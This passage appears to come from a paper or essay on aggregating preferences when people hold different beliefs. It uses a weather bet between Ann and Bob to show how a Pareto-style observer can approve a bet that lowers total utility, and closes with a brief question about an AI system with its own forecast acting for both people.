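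However, this observer may approve of something that is bound to do harm. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it won't. They want to make a bet that gives the winner 5 units of utility and takes 10 from the loser. Each expects to gain 3.5, so the observer approves, although the bet reduces their total utility by 5 whatever the weather. Mori's extension to differing beliefs gives society a single belief formed from everyone's. If that belief were halfway between Ann's and Bob's, each of them would have an expected loss of 2.5, and society would reject the bet. An AI system acting for both might have a better weather forecast than either of them, and its developers would then have to decide whether it should use Ann's and Bob's beliefs at all.
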